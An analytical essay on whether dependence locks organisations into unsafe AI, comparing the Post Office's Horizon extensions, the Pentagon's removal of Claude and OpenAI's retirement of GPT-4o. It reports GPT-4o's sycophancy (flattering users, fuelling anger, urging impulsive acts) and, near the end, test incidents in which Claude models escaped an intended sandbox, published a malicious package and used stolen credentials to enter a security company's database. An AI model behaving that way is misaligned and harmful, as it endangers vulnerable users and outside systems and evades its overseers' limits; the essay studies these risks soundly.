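Surveys of executives mostly record how hard they expect switching to be. Two public institutions have tried to remove a system they depended on. In 2021, the UK Post Office was already preparing to end its contract for Horizon, its branch accounting software, and its branches still use Horizon in late 2026. The Pentagon stopped using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, about seven months after the US government ordered its removal.

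Neither case is a clean test of whether operators keep unsafe AI models. Horizon is conventional software, and the Pentagon removed Claude because of a dispute over Anthropic's terms of use, not a safety fault in the model. But a court later confirmed that Horizon had done serious harm, and a large organisation had built Claude into its daily work.

### Horizon

Postmasters, who run local post office branches, use Horizon to record sales and balance their accounts. Faulty versions made money appear to be missing. Between 1999 and 2015, courts across the UK wrongly convicted around 1,000 people (Wise, 2026, *Post Office names Fujitsu's replacements to run scandal-hit Horizon system*). The Post Office also required postmasters to cover supposed shortfalls with their own money. It could therefore gain from the fault until somebody proved it, like the insurer that saves money when its letters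 wrongly refuse a claim.

The Post Office's adoption of Horizon also resembles sliding. Stotles' *The Fujitsu Post Office Contract*, a history by a company that sells data on public procurement, traces the system to a failed project with a different purpose. The original contract had gone to the lowest bidder, which ranked last on technical quality. When the project failed, the Post Office salvaged the partly built system for branch accounting, against the advice of its own IT specialists. It held no new competition, so it never compared Horizon with other accounting systems.

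Two decades later, in December 2019, the High Court found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust", though the judge considered later versions more robust. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. In July 2025 the first volume of a public inquiry's report concluded that some Post Office employees had known, or should have known, that the original version could make errors. Ignorance of the faults therefore can't explain why the Post Office kept the system, at least from the end of 2019.

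### Five years of extensions

Fujitsu supplies Horizon under an agreement dated July 1999, which was due to end in March 2023. On 6 April 2021, 17 days before the Court of Appeal's ruling, the Post Office announced an extension, and several more followed.

| Date of notice | Services extended | New end date | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Main Horizon contract | March 2024, with an option for another year | £42.5 million |
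| November 2023 | Data centres and network | March 2025 | About £36 million |
| March 2025 | Main Horizon contract | March 2026 | £63 million |
| November 2025 | Main Horizon contract | March 2027 | £41 million |

The Post Office had also extended the data-centre services once, in an April 2023 notice titled *Extension of Horizon Data Centre Operations and Central Network Services*. The Post Office originally valued the whole agreement at about £847 million. The latest extension brings the total to £2.479 billion, nearly three times as much.

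The first of these notices, the Post Office's *IT services* (2021), explains the decision almost entirely in terms of switching costs. Horizon combines five systems (financial services, banking, government services, mail and retail) written in outdated programming languages. A new contractor might not learn everything Fujitsu knew about Horizon, and the Post Office would have to pay for two services during the handover. The notice calls some of these expenses "sunk costs", but the Post Office hadn't spent the money yet and could avoid spending it by staying with Fujitsu, so they were switching costs.

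The notice also gives a reason to wait. Hiring another contractor for two years before moving to permanent new suppliers would mean two risky handovers in quick succession, while an extension would mean only one. The delivery company in the earlier example reasoned the same way when it kept its dangerous route-planning software for a year to avoid switching twice. In both cases, the argument is sound only if the permanent replacement is ready roughly when expected.

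In 2021 the Post Office planned to move Horizon from Fujitsu's data centres to a cloud provider by March 2023. In its November 2023 notice, *Extension of the Data Centre Operations and Central Network Services*, it reported that it had abandoned the move because of technical problems it "could not economically and technically overcome". Horizon would stay in Fujitsu's data centres until a new system, New Branch IT (NBIT), was ready.

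According to the Post Office's March 2025 notice, *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement*, significant delays to NBIT had become apparent in October 2023, a month before the Post Office named it as the replacement for Horizon. Stotles dates the end of the project to 2024.

The timing of the extensions made leaving harder. In the March 2025 notice, the Post Office argued that it had learned of the delays 17 months before the contract was due to end, which was too late to bring in an alternative. It gave a similar explanation that November, when it said that it had started looking for a company to take over Horizon in the summer and that the process would not finish by the following March. If finding and installing a replacement takes longer than a one-year extension, the only practical choice as each extension runs out is another extension.

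An earlier start could have broken this pattern. The search that began in summer 2025 should let Fujitsu leave in March 2027 at the earliest, about 20 months later. A search of the same length starting in October 2023 would have ended around mid-2025. The Post Office presumably didn't start one then because it still hoped NBIT would make it unnecessary.

However, the Post Office had a legal reason to describe its switching costs as very high, so the notices are not a neutral measure of the difficulty. It relied on regulation 72(1)(b), a procurement rule that allows a contract to be extended when changing contractor isn't feasible for economic or technical reasons and would cause significant inconvenience or duplicate costs. The failed move to the cloud suggests that much of the difficulty was real, but the notices give no figure for the cost of leaving.

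Switching costs did not cause all of the delay either. In May 2026 the Post Office awarded contracts to Accenture, a consulting firm, and OneView Commerce, which will supply a new till system. It then revoked its assessments of the bids and issued new ones, according to a copy of the award notice on Stotles. At the end of June, Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026) reported another postponement of the OneView contract. An organisation buying its first accounting system could have similar problems, even with no old system to replace.

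### Where Horizon stands

The Post Office announced in August 2026, in *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*, that it had signed with OneView and with Escher, which will supply a component of the new system. Accenture is taking over the day-to-day running of Horizon. According to the November 2025 notice, the Post Office may need to extend Fujitsu's contract by six to twelve months beyond March 2027.

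The Post Office will therefore change suppliers before it stops using the software. If the code still contains faults, Accenture will inherit them. Similarly, an AI operator that moves an open model to a new hosting company could carry the model's faults with it.

When the Post Office agreed the latest extension, it said it was determined to leave both Fujitsu and Horizon "as soon as possible", according to Black Country Radio's *Post Office agrees fresh extension to scandal-hit Fujitsu Horizon deal*. In inertia theory's terms, it was still held by constraints after losing its dedication. It was openly stuck, unlike the couples who aren't bothered by their constraints because they are happy.

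It is less clear that the Post Office is stuck with an unsafe system. The wrongful convictions ended in 2015, and Wise attributes the faults to previous versions. The extension the Post Office agreed in November 2024 also removed Fujitsu's duty to support prosecutions and other court cases. This is a form of correction, since it ended one of the software's most dangerous uses. An impartial observer might accept the current version for everyday accounts but not as grounds for sending anyone to prison. Horizon is therefore good evidence that an institution can fail for years to get rid of a system it no longer wants, but weaker evidence that an institution will keep using a system that is still doing serious harm.

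Compensation for harm done by an old version of a system, however large, gives an operator little reason to replace the current one. *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that by 25 October 2026 the authorities had settled 87% of claims and the bill had passed £1.7 billion, far more than the extensions cost. But the victims are owed this money whether or not branches keep using Horizon, and *H* in the exit rule includes only the harm that leaving would avoid. The bill might make managers more careful about what they buy next.

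### Claude at the Pentagon

The Pentagon came to depend on Claude much faster than the Post Office came to depend on Horizon. In July 2025, Anthropic announced a defence contract worth up to $200 million. Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, and staff used it to search large datasets and write software, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times. It also ran inside the Maven Smart System, the software company Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting. Maven used many prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

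By February 2026, the Pentagon had taken on many of the switching costs in the insurer's hypothetical bill: prompts, agents, security approvals and staff habits. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quotes an official who conceded that Claude would be difficult to replace quickly because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government work, which concerns the quality of the alternatives rather than the cost of switching.

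Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that it must be free to use defence software for "all lawful purposes" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

On 27 February President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company six months to hand over its services to another provider (Bloomberg, *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors*, 2026). In early March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Toropin (2026) calls this step unprecedented, and it could force other government contractors to stop using Claude too. Courts issued conflicting rulings on the blacklisting (Qué!,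 *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic*, 2026), but a federal appeals court upheld it in late September (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

### Resistance from users

Many of the people who used Claude didn't want to lose it. One IT contractor told Reuters that career IT staff at the Pentagon hated the decision because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". Developers complained that they would lose agents they had built to sift through data. A technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, hoping that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline.

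Only some of this resistance is evidence of lock-in. The contractor also thought Claude was the best model and complained that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Someone who would choose Claude again from scratch isn't locked in to it. The developers who stood to lose their agents are a clearer example of lock-in, because they would have had to rebuild them even if the new model had been just as good.

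The chief information officer's delay may have been rational, because when an order looks temporary, even people who could easily comply have a reason to wait. If the government had reversed the ban in July, an agency that moved to another model in April would have paid to switch twice. Some contractors considered removing Claude in a way that would let them bring it back quickly.

Other staff complied because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this". Some went back to searching data by hand in Microsoft Excel. For those tasks the Pentagon had, at least for a while, moved to the third level of exit and stopped using AI. This was possible because staff still knew how to do the work themselves, and fewer of them might have known how after ten years of relying on a model.

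### Seven months

Early estimates suggested that removal would be slow. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin replacing the Anthropic products then in use in military operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

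The time needed to change a model also depends little on how quickly an engineer can connect a new one. Scientific American reported that staff had to remove each integration separately, and that the replacement needed security approval before it could be used with a classified system. One interviewee said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. People who had used Claude for months knew how it tended to fail, and would have to learn the weaknesses of its replacement.

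Progress was uneven. By 20 March the Marine Corps had decided not to use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, Tech Times reported in *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The Air Force's research laboratory told its contractors to remove every Anthropic product by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026).

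On 10 September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved and that Maven had moved "months ago". 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, cites a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether. 정 describes the removal as about two months late, but the target was the end of August, so the delay was closer to five weeks by these dates.

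Seven months is much less than Saunders's 12 to 18. One possible reason is that Maven stayed in place. Palantir had to change the model inside it and rebuild some of the software, which may have needed less certification than a new system. The Pentagon may also have hurried the approvals, since its own leaders had set the deadline. If it did so by testing the new models less thoroughly, it sped up the switch by accepting a risk that might not become apparent for some time.

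An organisation can also meet a deadline by switching a tool off and leaving its staff to manage without it, so the end of Claude's use does not show that it was fully replaced. Michael said that the transition had "been great", that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and that they found Grok far faster than either. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS that the change had not hampered operations. Both men had reasons to describe it as a success, since Michael was defending the department's policy in the middle of a lawsuit and Palantir is a military contractor.

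One official was less positive, telling Vincent that a task that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. But the official mainly blamed restrictions on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work, where users can't build agents or connect the models to their email, so Claude might have been just as slow there. No published comparison seems to measure the same military tasks before and after the change.

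### Why one took so much longer

| | Horizon at the Post Office | Claude at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the contract to the push for removal | About 20 years | About eight months |
| Who wanted it out | The Post Office's own management, after the 2019 judgment | The president and the defence secretary |
| Substitutes | None that met every need without major development | Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI |
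| Who bore the harm | Postmasters | Not applicable, since the dispute was not about harm from a fault |
| Time to exit | Still in use seven years after the judgment | About seven months |

The availability of substitutes probably explains much of the difference. If a minister had given the Post Office six months to stop using Horizon in 2021, either branches would have had to stop offering some services or the minister would have had to grant an exemption. By the Post Office's account, no other system on the market could do all of Horizon's work without significant development. In Claude's case, several companies already sold models that could do much of the same work, even if officials thought them slightly worse.

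But the Pentagon had those substitutes before February 2026 and had not switched. Its staff preferred Claude and had built their work around it, and some put off leaving even after the order. The substitutes made a quick exit possible, but the staff would probably have stayed if someone with authority over them had not ordered the change.

Who bears the switching cost also matters. Hegseth set the deadline, but staff and contractors had to rebuild the workflows and put up with the disruption. The Post Office's managers would themselves have been held responsible if tills had stopped working across the country. Under the exit rule, people who can pass most of the switching cost on to others will be more willing to leave. This could speed up the removal of an unsafe model, but it could equally lead an official to abandon a good one.

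The contrast loosely fits the inertia theory's claim about order. The Post Office slid into Horizon and then struggled to get out, while the Pentagon had formally approved Claude for classified work. However, the Post Office had used its system for about 20 years longer, had no ready substitute and faced no deadline from above, and any of these could account for the difference. The Pentagon hadn't settled everything in advance either, since it was still arguing with Anthropic over what it could use Claude for when the model was already part of its operations. Michael thinks the Pentagon's mistake was relying on a single model at all.

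Horizon may also overstate how hard AI models are to replace. A model usually sits behind a fairly simple connection that accepts and returns text, so an operator can change it without rewriting everything around it. Horizon's accounting rules, by contrast, were built into its code. Coding agents might now make that code much cheaper to rewrite than it was in 2021, though somebody would still have to check that the new system balanced every branch's accounts correctly.

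Claude's removal could mislead in the opposite direction. The government objected to limits that Anthropic had stated openly, so nobody at the Pentagon had to discover a hidden fault, persuade colleagues that it was serious or admit to having harmed anyone. In this case, the buyer's freedom to leave worked against the developer's safety limits. If Claude had been inventing details in intelligence summaries, users who thought it the best model available might have defended it, and the Pentagon's leaders might not have known they had a reason to remove it.

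## GPT-4o and the users who wanted to keep it

Leaders at both the Post Office and the Pentagon wanted a system gone. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and when it later tried to withdraw the model, thousands of users objected. GPT-4o had been the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days, according to Wu (2026) in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. Because OpenAI had both developed the model and operated ChatGPT, it could switch the model off without anyone else's agreement.

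### The sycophantic update

Sycophancy in an AI model is a tendency to win people's approval at the expense of accurate or useful answers. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that it can arise when a model is trained on people's ratings of its answers, because training can favour answers that appeal to the raters' quirks over better ones.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

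Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision. User approval is a poor way to detect whether a model pleases users too much.

OpenAI says its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. But The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* says that an internal team did warn about it, and that managers overrode the warning because they put engagement first. The article draws on reporting by the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal.

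OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours. The update had been in use for less than a week, so few people can have grown attached to it.

### Removal, return and retirement

The restored version was still sycophantic, though less so, according to The Decoder. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Within hours, thousands of people were posting petitions and protests, many under the hashtag #Keep4o (Lai, 2026, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*). One student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying subscribers.

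OpenAI (2026) later gave two reasons for this reversal: some subscribers had needed more time to move particular uses, such as coming up with creative ideas, and they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The first reason is a switching cost, which should shrink as people adapt, but the second is a preference that extra time does not remove.

OpenAI also restricted GPT-4o while keeping it available. In September 2025 it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had selected. This correction took GPT-4o out of some of the conversations where it seemed most likely to do harm. Many of the users who wanted to keep GPT-4o valued it for those conversations, and the switching became one of their complaints.

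In a question-and-answer session that October, Altman said that some users loved the model and that it was causing others "harm that they really didn't want". He promised to keep it available to paying adults.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did. It said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had better personalities and let users adjust their warmth, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people used. OpenAI didn't mention safety in the announcement. According to The Decoder, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had said in internal meetings that GPT-4o's potential for harm was difficult to contain and that they preferred to move users to safer models.

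The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among the paying subscribers who could choose it. If 5% of ChatGPT's users were subscribers, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. The Decoder estimates that 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people.

OpenAI did not immediately change its API, which developers use to connect their own software to its models. But on 17 February it removed the API version that had tracked the one in ChatGPT, and Wu notes that it never released a fixed copy of that version. Two earlier fixed versions, from August and November 2024, are still available in early December 2026. OpenAI will shut both down on 14 January 2027, eleven months after it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

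Developers received three months' notice of this retirement, although OpenAI's current policy promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable. The published schedule gives no reason for the shorter notice. The reason is probably not a fault specific to GPT-4o, because GPT-4.1 is being retired on the same day with the same notice.

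### The alleged harms and the lawsuits

By the time GPT-4o left ChatGPT, doctors had linked it to psychotic delusions in some users, and a California judge had decided to combine 13 lawsuits against OpenAI. According to The Decoder, the lawsuits involve ChatGPT users who killed themselves, attempted suicide or had mental breakdowns, and at least one who killed another person. Lawyers for the victims allege that the model put engagement and long conversations ahead of safety.

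The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected roughly 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. GPT-4o was the default model in the most popular chatbot, so it would probably dominate any such list even if it were no more dangerous than other models. Tests that give several models the same conversations are more informative. The Decoder cites one, SpiralBench, as evidence that GPT-4o was particularly prone to sycophancy.

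The litigation has grown since the retirement. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The eight states allege that OpenAI falsely presented its products as safe. They also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. Their complaints extend well beyond GPT-4o to children's data and AI agents that commit computer crimes.

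Four more people or families sued in San Francisco on the same day, and their lawyers expect these cases to join the combined proceeding. All of these claims remain allegations. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families were still learning whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

It is therefore not settled whether GPT-4o was unsafe. The April 2025 update almost certainly was, since OpenAI concluded that it should not have launched the update. Altman's admission that the version users fought to keep was harming some people is strong evidence that it was unsafe too, but a fair assessment must also consider the people it helped.

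### The users' case for keeping it

Some users credit GPT-4o with saving their lives. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist, said her AI persona made her feel affirmed and understood. She feared that the shutdown could lead to suicides. Other users had built their work around the model. One told OpenAI that losing it without notice was "a huge blow to business".

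Two studies have tried to measure how common these reasons were. Lai collected every English-language post on X with the hashtag #Keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025, a total of 1,482 after removing duplicates. Two researchers read them all, agreed on ten categories and coded each post. About 27% of posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described dependence on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. Another 59% fitted none of the categories.

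The 27% is a share of posts, not of users. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a campaign hashtag, and people may exaggerate their grief when they write for an audience. The figure shows that attachment was a prominent part of the protest, but it can't be used to estimate how many ChatGPT users were attached to GPT-4o.

Lai also found that 28% of posts mentioning the loss of a choice used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts. Some people therefore objected to how OpenAI removed the model, as well as to its absence.

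Wu's study is larger, covering 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, coded the posts using categories that Wu had defined. Of the posts clear enough to code, 40% gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it, and each could count towards two reasons. The last column below is an interpretation and not part of Wu's coding.

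| Reason | Share of posts giving a reason | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 37% | Inertia or preference |
| Conversational style and quality of answers | 31% | Preference |
| Users' rights | 29% | Neither |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% | Mostly preference |
| Public value and ethics | 25% | Neither |
| Personalised support and shared history | 11% | Mostly inertia |

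### What kept GPT-4o in use

Replacing GPT-4o was technically easy. OpenAI had restored an older version in about a day in April 2025, and by August it had a successor ready, which the Post Office never had. Yet OpenAI did not remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good until 190 days after first removing it.

The obstacle to removing GPT-4o was the goodwill and revenue OpenAI stood to lose. According to The Decoder, the model helped bring big jumps in ChatGPT's daily users. Wu cites an estimate that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose by 22% on the day OpenAI announced the model. When OpenAI finally retired it, more than 21,000 people had signed a petition against the decision and some were cancelling their subscriptions, as Small (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*.

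Under the exit rule, OpenAI probably had less to lose by withdrawing the model in January than in August, because most users had moved to GPT-5.2. It could probably also expect to bear a larger share of any future harm, because families had sued. Removing the model wouldn't change what OpenAI might owe for earlier deaths, but each new case made it more plausible that the company would have to pay for the next death. Outsiders can't tell which change mattered more.

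Users also bore a burden, some more than others. The people still choosing GPT-4o in January 2026 were probably the most attached to it, and some may have been the most vulnerable. Either keeping or removing the model could harm them. Abruptly removing it might therefore be the wrong way to end access, even if OpenAI should never have released it.

In a Chinese case, the decision was not left to the developer. On 3 July 2026 ByteDance told users of Doubao, its AI app, that it would shut down the feature for creating their own agents, which many people used to make companions. The feature closed on 15 July, the day new national rules on humanlike AI were due to take effect. Ma and Zhang (2026) confirmed the plan in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, published in the Global Times, a state newspaper. ChinaTechNews' *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen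 shutdowns* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, adds that the rules apply to bots that offer sustained emotional interaction but not to workplace agents.

Users protested there too, and some asked to pay to keep their companions, according to Huxiu's *你的AI对象，要被强制“下线”了* (2026). Doubao let them move some data to another ByteDance app, but not the companions' memories of past conversations. In September, Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) still reported an "emotional void" among users.

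ByteDance's users had twelve days' notice and, unlike OpenAI's, got no reprieve. The rules are the obvious explanation, though an analyst told Ma and Zhang that the feature may also have had little commercial value. If so, ByteDance had less to lose than OpenAI, whose protesters included paying subscribers. The Chinese shutdown was also much broader, because it removed companions whether or not they had done harm.

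### Inertia or preference

Many #Keep4o users would gladly have chosen GPT-4o again because they thought it was warmer, more creative or better at understanding them than its successors. They were therefore not locked in, and in the inertia theory's terms, their attachment was dedication rather than constraint. They were closer to the Pentagon contractor who considered Claude the best model available than to the Post Office managers who were stuck with Horizon.

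The steps people had to take to use GPT-4o after August 2025 also suggest that they preferred it. Inertia usually favours the default, as it did in Handel's study of health insurance. Once OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default, a passive user would have ended up with the new model. Anyone still using GPT-4o had to pay for a subscription and select the older model. Some of the shift to GPT-5.2 that OpenAI cited may have been due to inertia among people who never looked at the list of models.

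Time should also have helped users whose only problem was the trouble of switching, since they had six months after the restoration to rewrite their prompts and get used to another model. But Wu found that posting peaked around the February retirement, even though OpenAI had given two weeks' notice and made its newer models warmer. This is only modest evidence that users had other reasons to stay, because post counts don't show how many people were posting, and the campaign was better organised by then.

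Other evidence fits inertia better. *Emotional Reliance on AI*, by Cheong, Chen and colleagues, cites an OpenAI report that the heaviest users wanted a chatbot's voice and personality to stay consistent, while casual users didn't much mind changes. A new product could satisfy someone who wants a warmer model, but any change is a loss to someone who wants the same model, whatever it is like. Huxiu describes a similar problem at Chinese companies that sell companion apps abroad, where even a more capable model can upset users by changing a character they have grown close to.

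An experiment could test whether users preferred GPT-4o because of their history with it or because its answers were more appealing. Researchers could ask long-standing GPT-4o users and people who had never used it to compare its answers with a successor's, without telling them which was which. If only the long-standing users preferred GPT-4o, their history with it would be the likely reason. If both groups preferred it, its answers would be more appealing even to people with no history with it, but that wouldn't make it safer.

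Even a sincere preference can come from dependence. Users who had confided in GPT-4o for a year may have disparaged GPT-5 the way committed partners in Rusbult's research disparage attractive alternatives. They had also become attached before much was known about the risks. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that posts about emotional engagement began to rise on the Reddit forum in May 2024, just after GPT-4o came out and long before public discussion of the effects on mental health. This looks like sliding, since people who opened an app for help with an email could come to confide in it without deciding to.

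The GPT-4o case departs from the inertia theory, which holds that moving in together doesn't by itself make couples more dedicated. Use alone seems to have made people more dedicated to GPT-4o, and training encouraged this. According to The Decoder, OpenAI showed users millions of pairs of answers and used their choices to train updates to the model. That process could make GPT-4o both more likeable and more sycophantic, so users' affection is weak evidence that the model was good for them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers such attachment a safety concern in its own right, because it can lead people to oppose a model's retirement.

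Lower switching costs would do little for users who wanted GPT-4o's personality. Even a perfect copy of their conversations and settings would not reproduce it, though it would help users who dreaded starting again. A warning about the model's alleged harms might persuade a few, but many #Keep4o users already knew about those harms and disputed them or thought the benefits were greater.

Researchers at a workshop described by Cheong and colleagues disagreed about whether developers should override such a preference. Some wanted developers to design systems to be less sycophantic and less humanlike, while others thought users should be free to choose emotionally responsive systems. The case for free choice is reasonable for an adult who understands the risk and bears it alone. It is much weaker for someone whose delusions the model is reinforcing, and a developer can't always tell these two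 kinds of user apart.

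## Does dependence lead to unsafe lock-in? The argument premise by premise

The worry about unsafe lock-in depends on five premises:

1. Organisations and users come to depend on AI systems without clearly deciding to.
2. Dependence makes a system costly to leave, whether or not the system is sound.
3. Serious faults often appear only after dependence has formed.
4. Whoever decides whether to leave bears the switching cost but little of the harm.
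5. No cheaper correction is available.

An operator for whom all five premises hold will probably keep an unsafe model, because under the exit rule its switching cost is high and it would gain little by leaving. If each premise held for 80% of operators, independently of the others, all five would hold for only about a third. In practice the premises are probably somewhat correlated. For example, an insurer that no longer employs letter writers has a high switching cost and nobody who can check the model's work.

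### Dependence without a decision

Organisations can slide into dependence much as couples slide into living together, even though they make many formal decisions. *The AI Substitution Trap*, a blog essay about AI and staffing, describes how employees use AI to work faster, managers conclude that they need fewer employees, and the firm then cuts staff and redesigns the work around the system. The purchasing department may treat this as buying software and the personnel department as saving on wages, without either considering whether the firm should lose the ability to do the work itself.

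Organisations have some protection that couples lack. Somebody has to sign a contract, and large firms usually review a product's legal and security risks first. The Pentagon, for example, formally approved Claude for classified networks. But these reviews mostly concern the purchase, and dependence comes from how people use the product afterwards. An insurer might approve a model to draft letters that staff will check, and find two years later that nobody checks them.

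A firm can also make a clear decision for a poor reason. The essay argues that firms copy one another when they are unsure what AI can do, partly because managers fear being wrong alone more than being wrong with everyone else. Such a firm resembles the people in Stanley and Rhoades's survey who moved in together mainly because it made financial sense, and whose marriages ended unusually often.

The premise that people come to depend on AI without deciding to is plausible for individual users and for employees who start with a free tool. It is less plausible for banks and hospitals, and nobody seems to have measured how often it happens in organisations. But an operator that chose its model carefully is just as locked in if it later discovers a fault and can't afford to switch. If organisations do usually decide first, fewer of them should end up with unsafe models, but some still will.

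### The cost of leaving

Breaking a joint lease costs a couple the same whether they are happy or miserable. Similarly, the insurer would have to rework its prompts and retest its letters even if the old model had never invented an exclusion.

AI companies have this problem with their own software. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #192* that OpenAI and Anthropic both still build mainly on Slack, a messaging service, because nobody has time to find something better. This was in October 2026, after security researchers had got into Anthropic's Slack account through other companies' software. That is one commentator's explanation, and the companies may simply like Slack. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic has moved off Git, a widely used system for managing code, so it can leave an established tool when it wants to.

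People don't build much around a product they can see is bad. If the insurer's model had got every second letter wrong, the managers would have dropped it within a week. Large switching costs therefore accumulate mostly around systems that seem to work, which include good systems and systems whose faults are rare or hard to see.

Software is also easier to leave than a household in one respect, because an operator can run the old and new systems side by side. The insurer could send 5% of its letters, about 830, to a new model for a month. At the old model's rate of one false exclusion in fifty, it would expect about 17 false exclusions, so finding only three or four would be good evidence that the new model was better. It could then move the rest gradually, and move them back if something went wrong. However, the insurer would have to pay for both systems in the meantime, and one month's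 letters won't reveal rare faults.

Coding agents are making migration cheaper, which is the main reason to doubt that this premise will stay true. *The AI Substitution Trap* lists four things an organisation needs in order to leave: a contract that allows it, data and workflows that it can move, enough money for the transition, and people who understand the work. Agents make data and workflows easier to move and reduce the money needed, but they do little about the contract or the people. The premise holds today, but for simple tasks the cost may soon be too small to stop anyone from leaving a model they know to be dangerous.

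### Faults that appear late

A person may learn only after moving in that a partner has very different expectations about work or children. Faults in AI systems can also appear late, simply because a trial involves much less use than normal operation. Suppose the insurer tries a model on 5,000 letters. A fault that affects one letter in fifty would spoil about 100 of them, and anyone who compared the letters with the policies would notice. A fault that affects one letter in 20,000 has a 78% chance of not occurring in the trial. Once the model writes 200,000 letters a year, that fault will occur about ten times a year.

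Developers test their models much more thoroughly than that and still miss faults. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic concluded that the model had acted recklessly and explained away evidence that its surroundings were real.

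Anthropic regularly runs these tests before releasing a model, so evidence of the fault existed early, but nobody noticed it. The company found three of the incidents in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, so it didn't find the fourth incident until August, seven months after it happened. Its other checks before release had not indicated misbehaviour this serious. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and it did not conclude until September that the models' own behaviour was a large part of the problem.

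These incidents are weaker evidence about ordinary operators. The models had instructions to break into a computer and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models, and the company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in everyday use. But less dramatic problems go unnoticed too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of that name, says that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. EleutherAI, an AI research group, found signs in Anthropic's published model reports that newer audits of older models detect more misbehaviour than earlier audits of the same models did.

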